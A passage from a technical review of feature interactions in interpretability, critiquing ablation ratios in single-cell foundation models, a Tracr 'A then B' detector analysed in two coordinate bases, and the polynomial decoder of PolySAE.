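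$$R_{AB} = \frac{|d_{AB}|}{|d_A| + |d_B|}$$

where d is Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

For 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the paper reports a median ratio of 0.74 and no synergy, which it defines as a ratio above 1. It attributes this result to a companion study, Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), but the March 2026 version of that study lists joint ablation of two features as unexplored.

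Kendiukhov then tested eight triplets, each with one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. The ratio averaged about 0.6 for the seven same-pathway triplets and was 0.56 for the one that combined DNA damage with cell division. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects on downstream features exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are ablated.

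If redundancy means that features can stand in for each other, redundant features have ratios above 1, not below 1. If both features are necessary, ablating either one has the full effect and ablating the second adds nothing, so the ratio is 1/2. Ratios below 1 therefore fit features that form successive steps of one computation, which is plausible for features from the same pathway in layers 0, 5 and 11.

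Purely additive effects could also produce these numbers. The companion study's method divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes across cells. Suppose the triplet study did the same, and two features have equal, additive effects that vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √2, so the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. The reported ratios of 0.74 and about 0.6 are close to these values. The average changes before division would show whether the features interact at all.

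The choice of features further limits the conclusion. Kendiukhov grouped features because they had the same or related annotations, so the results are weak evidence about typical pairs. A search for features that depend on each other should also combine features from different pathways, but only one triplet did. Requiring annotations also excludes important features, since eight of the 20 layer-5 features with the most downstream effects had none.

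### An "A then B" detector in two bases

A computation can need an interaction term in one set of coordinates and not in another. Erramilli demonstrated this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers and labels the coordinates that hold each program variable. The program detects the symbol A followed by B in sequences of A, B and C. Erramilli tried to predict the detector's value from two sets of coordinates, using all 243 possible sequences:

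| Available coordinates | Terms in the formula | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the finished detector | single | 100% |
| Current and previous symbol only | single | about half |
| Current and previous symbol only | single and products | 100% |

The detector for A followed by B is a single additive term when it has its own coordinate, but when only its inputs are available, the formula must include the product of "the previous symbol is A" and "the current symbol is B".

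The figure of one half follows from the variance decomposition. If the three symbols are equally likely and independent, each condition holds with probability 1/3 and both hold with probability 1/9. The detector's variance is then 8/81. Each condition explains 2/81 on its own, and their product explains the remaining 4/81.

Erramilli also checked that the model's output uses the detector, by replacing its coordinates in the final residual stream with values predicted from the inputs. The output was only partly correct (R² of about 0.55) when the predictions used single terms, and fully correct when they also included products. The edit came just before the output, so the test does not show how earlier layers would respond to such an edit.

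Whether a behaviour looks additive or looks like an interaction could depend on which features the SAE learns. If it learns an "A then B" feature, the behaviour looks additive, but if it learns only separate features for A and B, the same behaviour looks like a pairwise interaction. The low residuals that Ma and colleagues found may partly reflect SAE features that already combine several inputs. A claim that a model relies on few interactions therefore has to specify the features used.

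### Products in the decoder

Instead of giving each combination its own feature, an SAE can represent combinations as products. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE must represent either with a dedicated feature or as a sum of features such as "star" and "coffee". Their decoder adds terms for pairs and triples:

$$\hat x = b + Az + \lambda_2 B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3 \Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

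The vector z holds the feature activations, z ⊗ z lists all their pairwise products, and the columns of A, B and Γ are the directions that the terms add. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each an independent direction. PolySAE therefore combines the features into a small number of shared dimensions, typically 64, and computes the products there. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

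Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of ordinary SAE on four language models. Single features from PolySAE classified texts better, with F1 scores about 8 points higher on average. However, PolySAE's reconstruction error, to two decimal places, was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. If ordinary SAEs were missing a lot of product structure, PolySAE's extra terms should have reduced this error. The results therefore support the claim that PolySAE learns more useful single features more strongly than the claim that activations require products.

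They also found that the strength of a pair's product term barely correlated with how often the two features occur together (r = 0.06), while the covariance of ordinary SAE activations correlated strongly with it (r = 0.82). They take this as a sign that the products capture meaning instead of co-occurrence. But covariance itself measures how activations occur together, so its high correlation is unsurprising. Random product weights would also have a correlation near 0. Their examples, such as "genetic" and "mod" combining in "genetically-modified", are more informative, but they are selected cases.

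Even a strong product term is an interaction in reconstruction, which may not affect behaviour. Let b_ij be the direction that the decoder adds for each unit of z_i z_j. If the score depends linearly on the activation, with weights w, the features' second difference is

$$(w \cdot b_{ij})\, z_i z_j$$

This is 0 if b_ij is perpendicular to w, however large b_ij is. Conversely, an ordinary SAE has no product terms, but its features can still interact in their effects on the model's behaviour because later layers are nonlinear.

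In the steering experiment in *PolySAE*, Koromilas and colleagues added the single directions of two features to GPT-2's activations, without the product direction, and checked whether a word for the combined concept became more likely. The word's rank improved over no steering in 230 of 324 cases, and PolySAE's directions beat those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of 27 concepts. These results support the usefulness of the single directions, but they do not connect the two kinds of interaction. An experimenter could test the products by removing only a pair's product term from the activation and measuring the change in the score.
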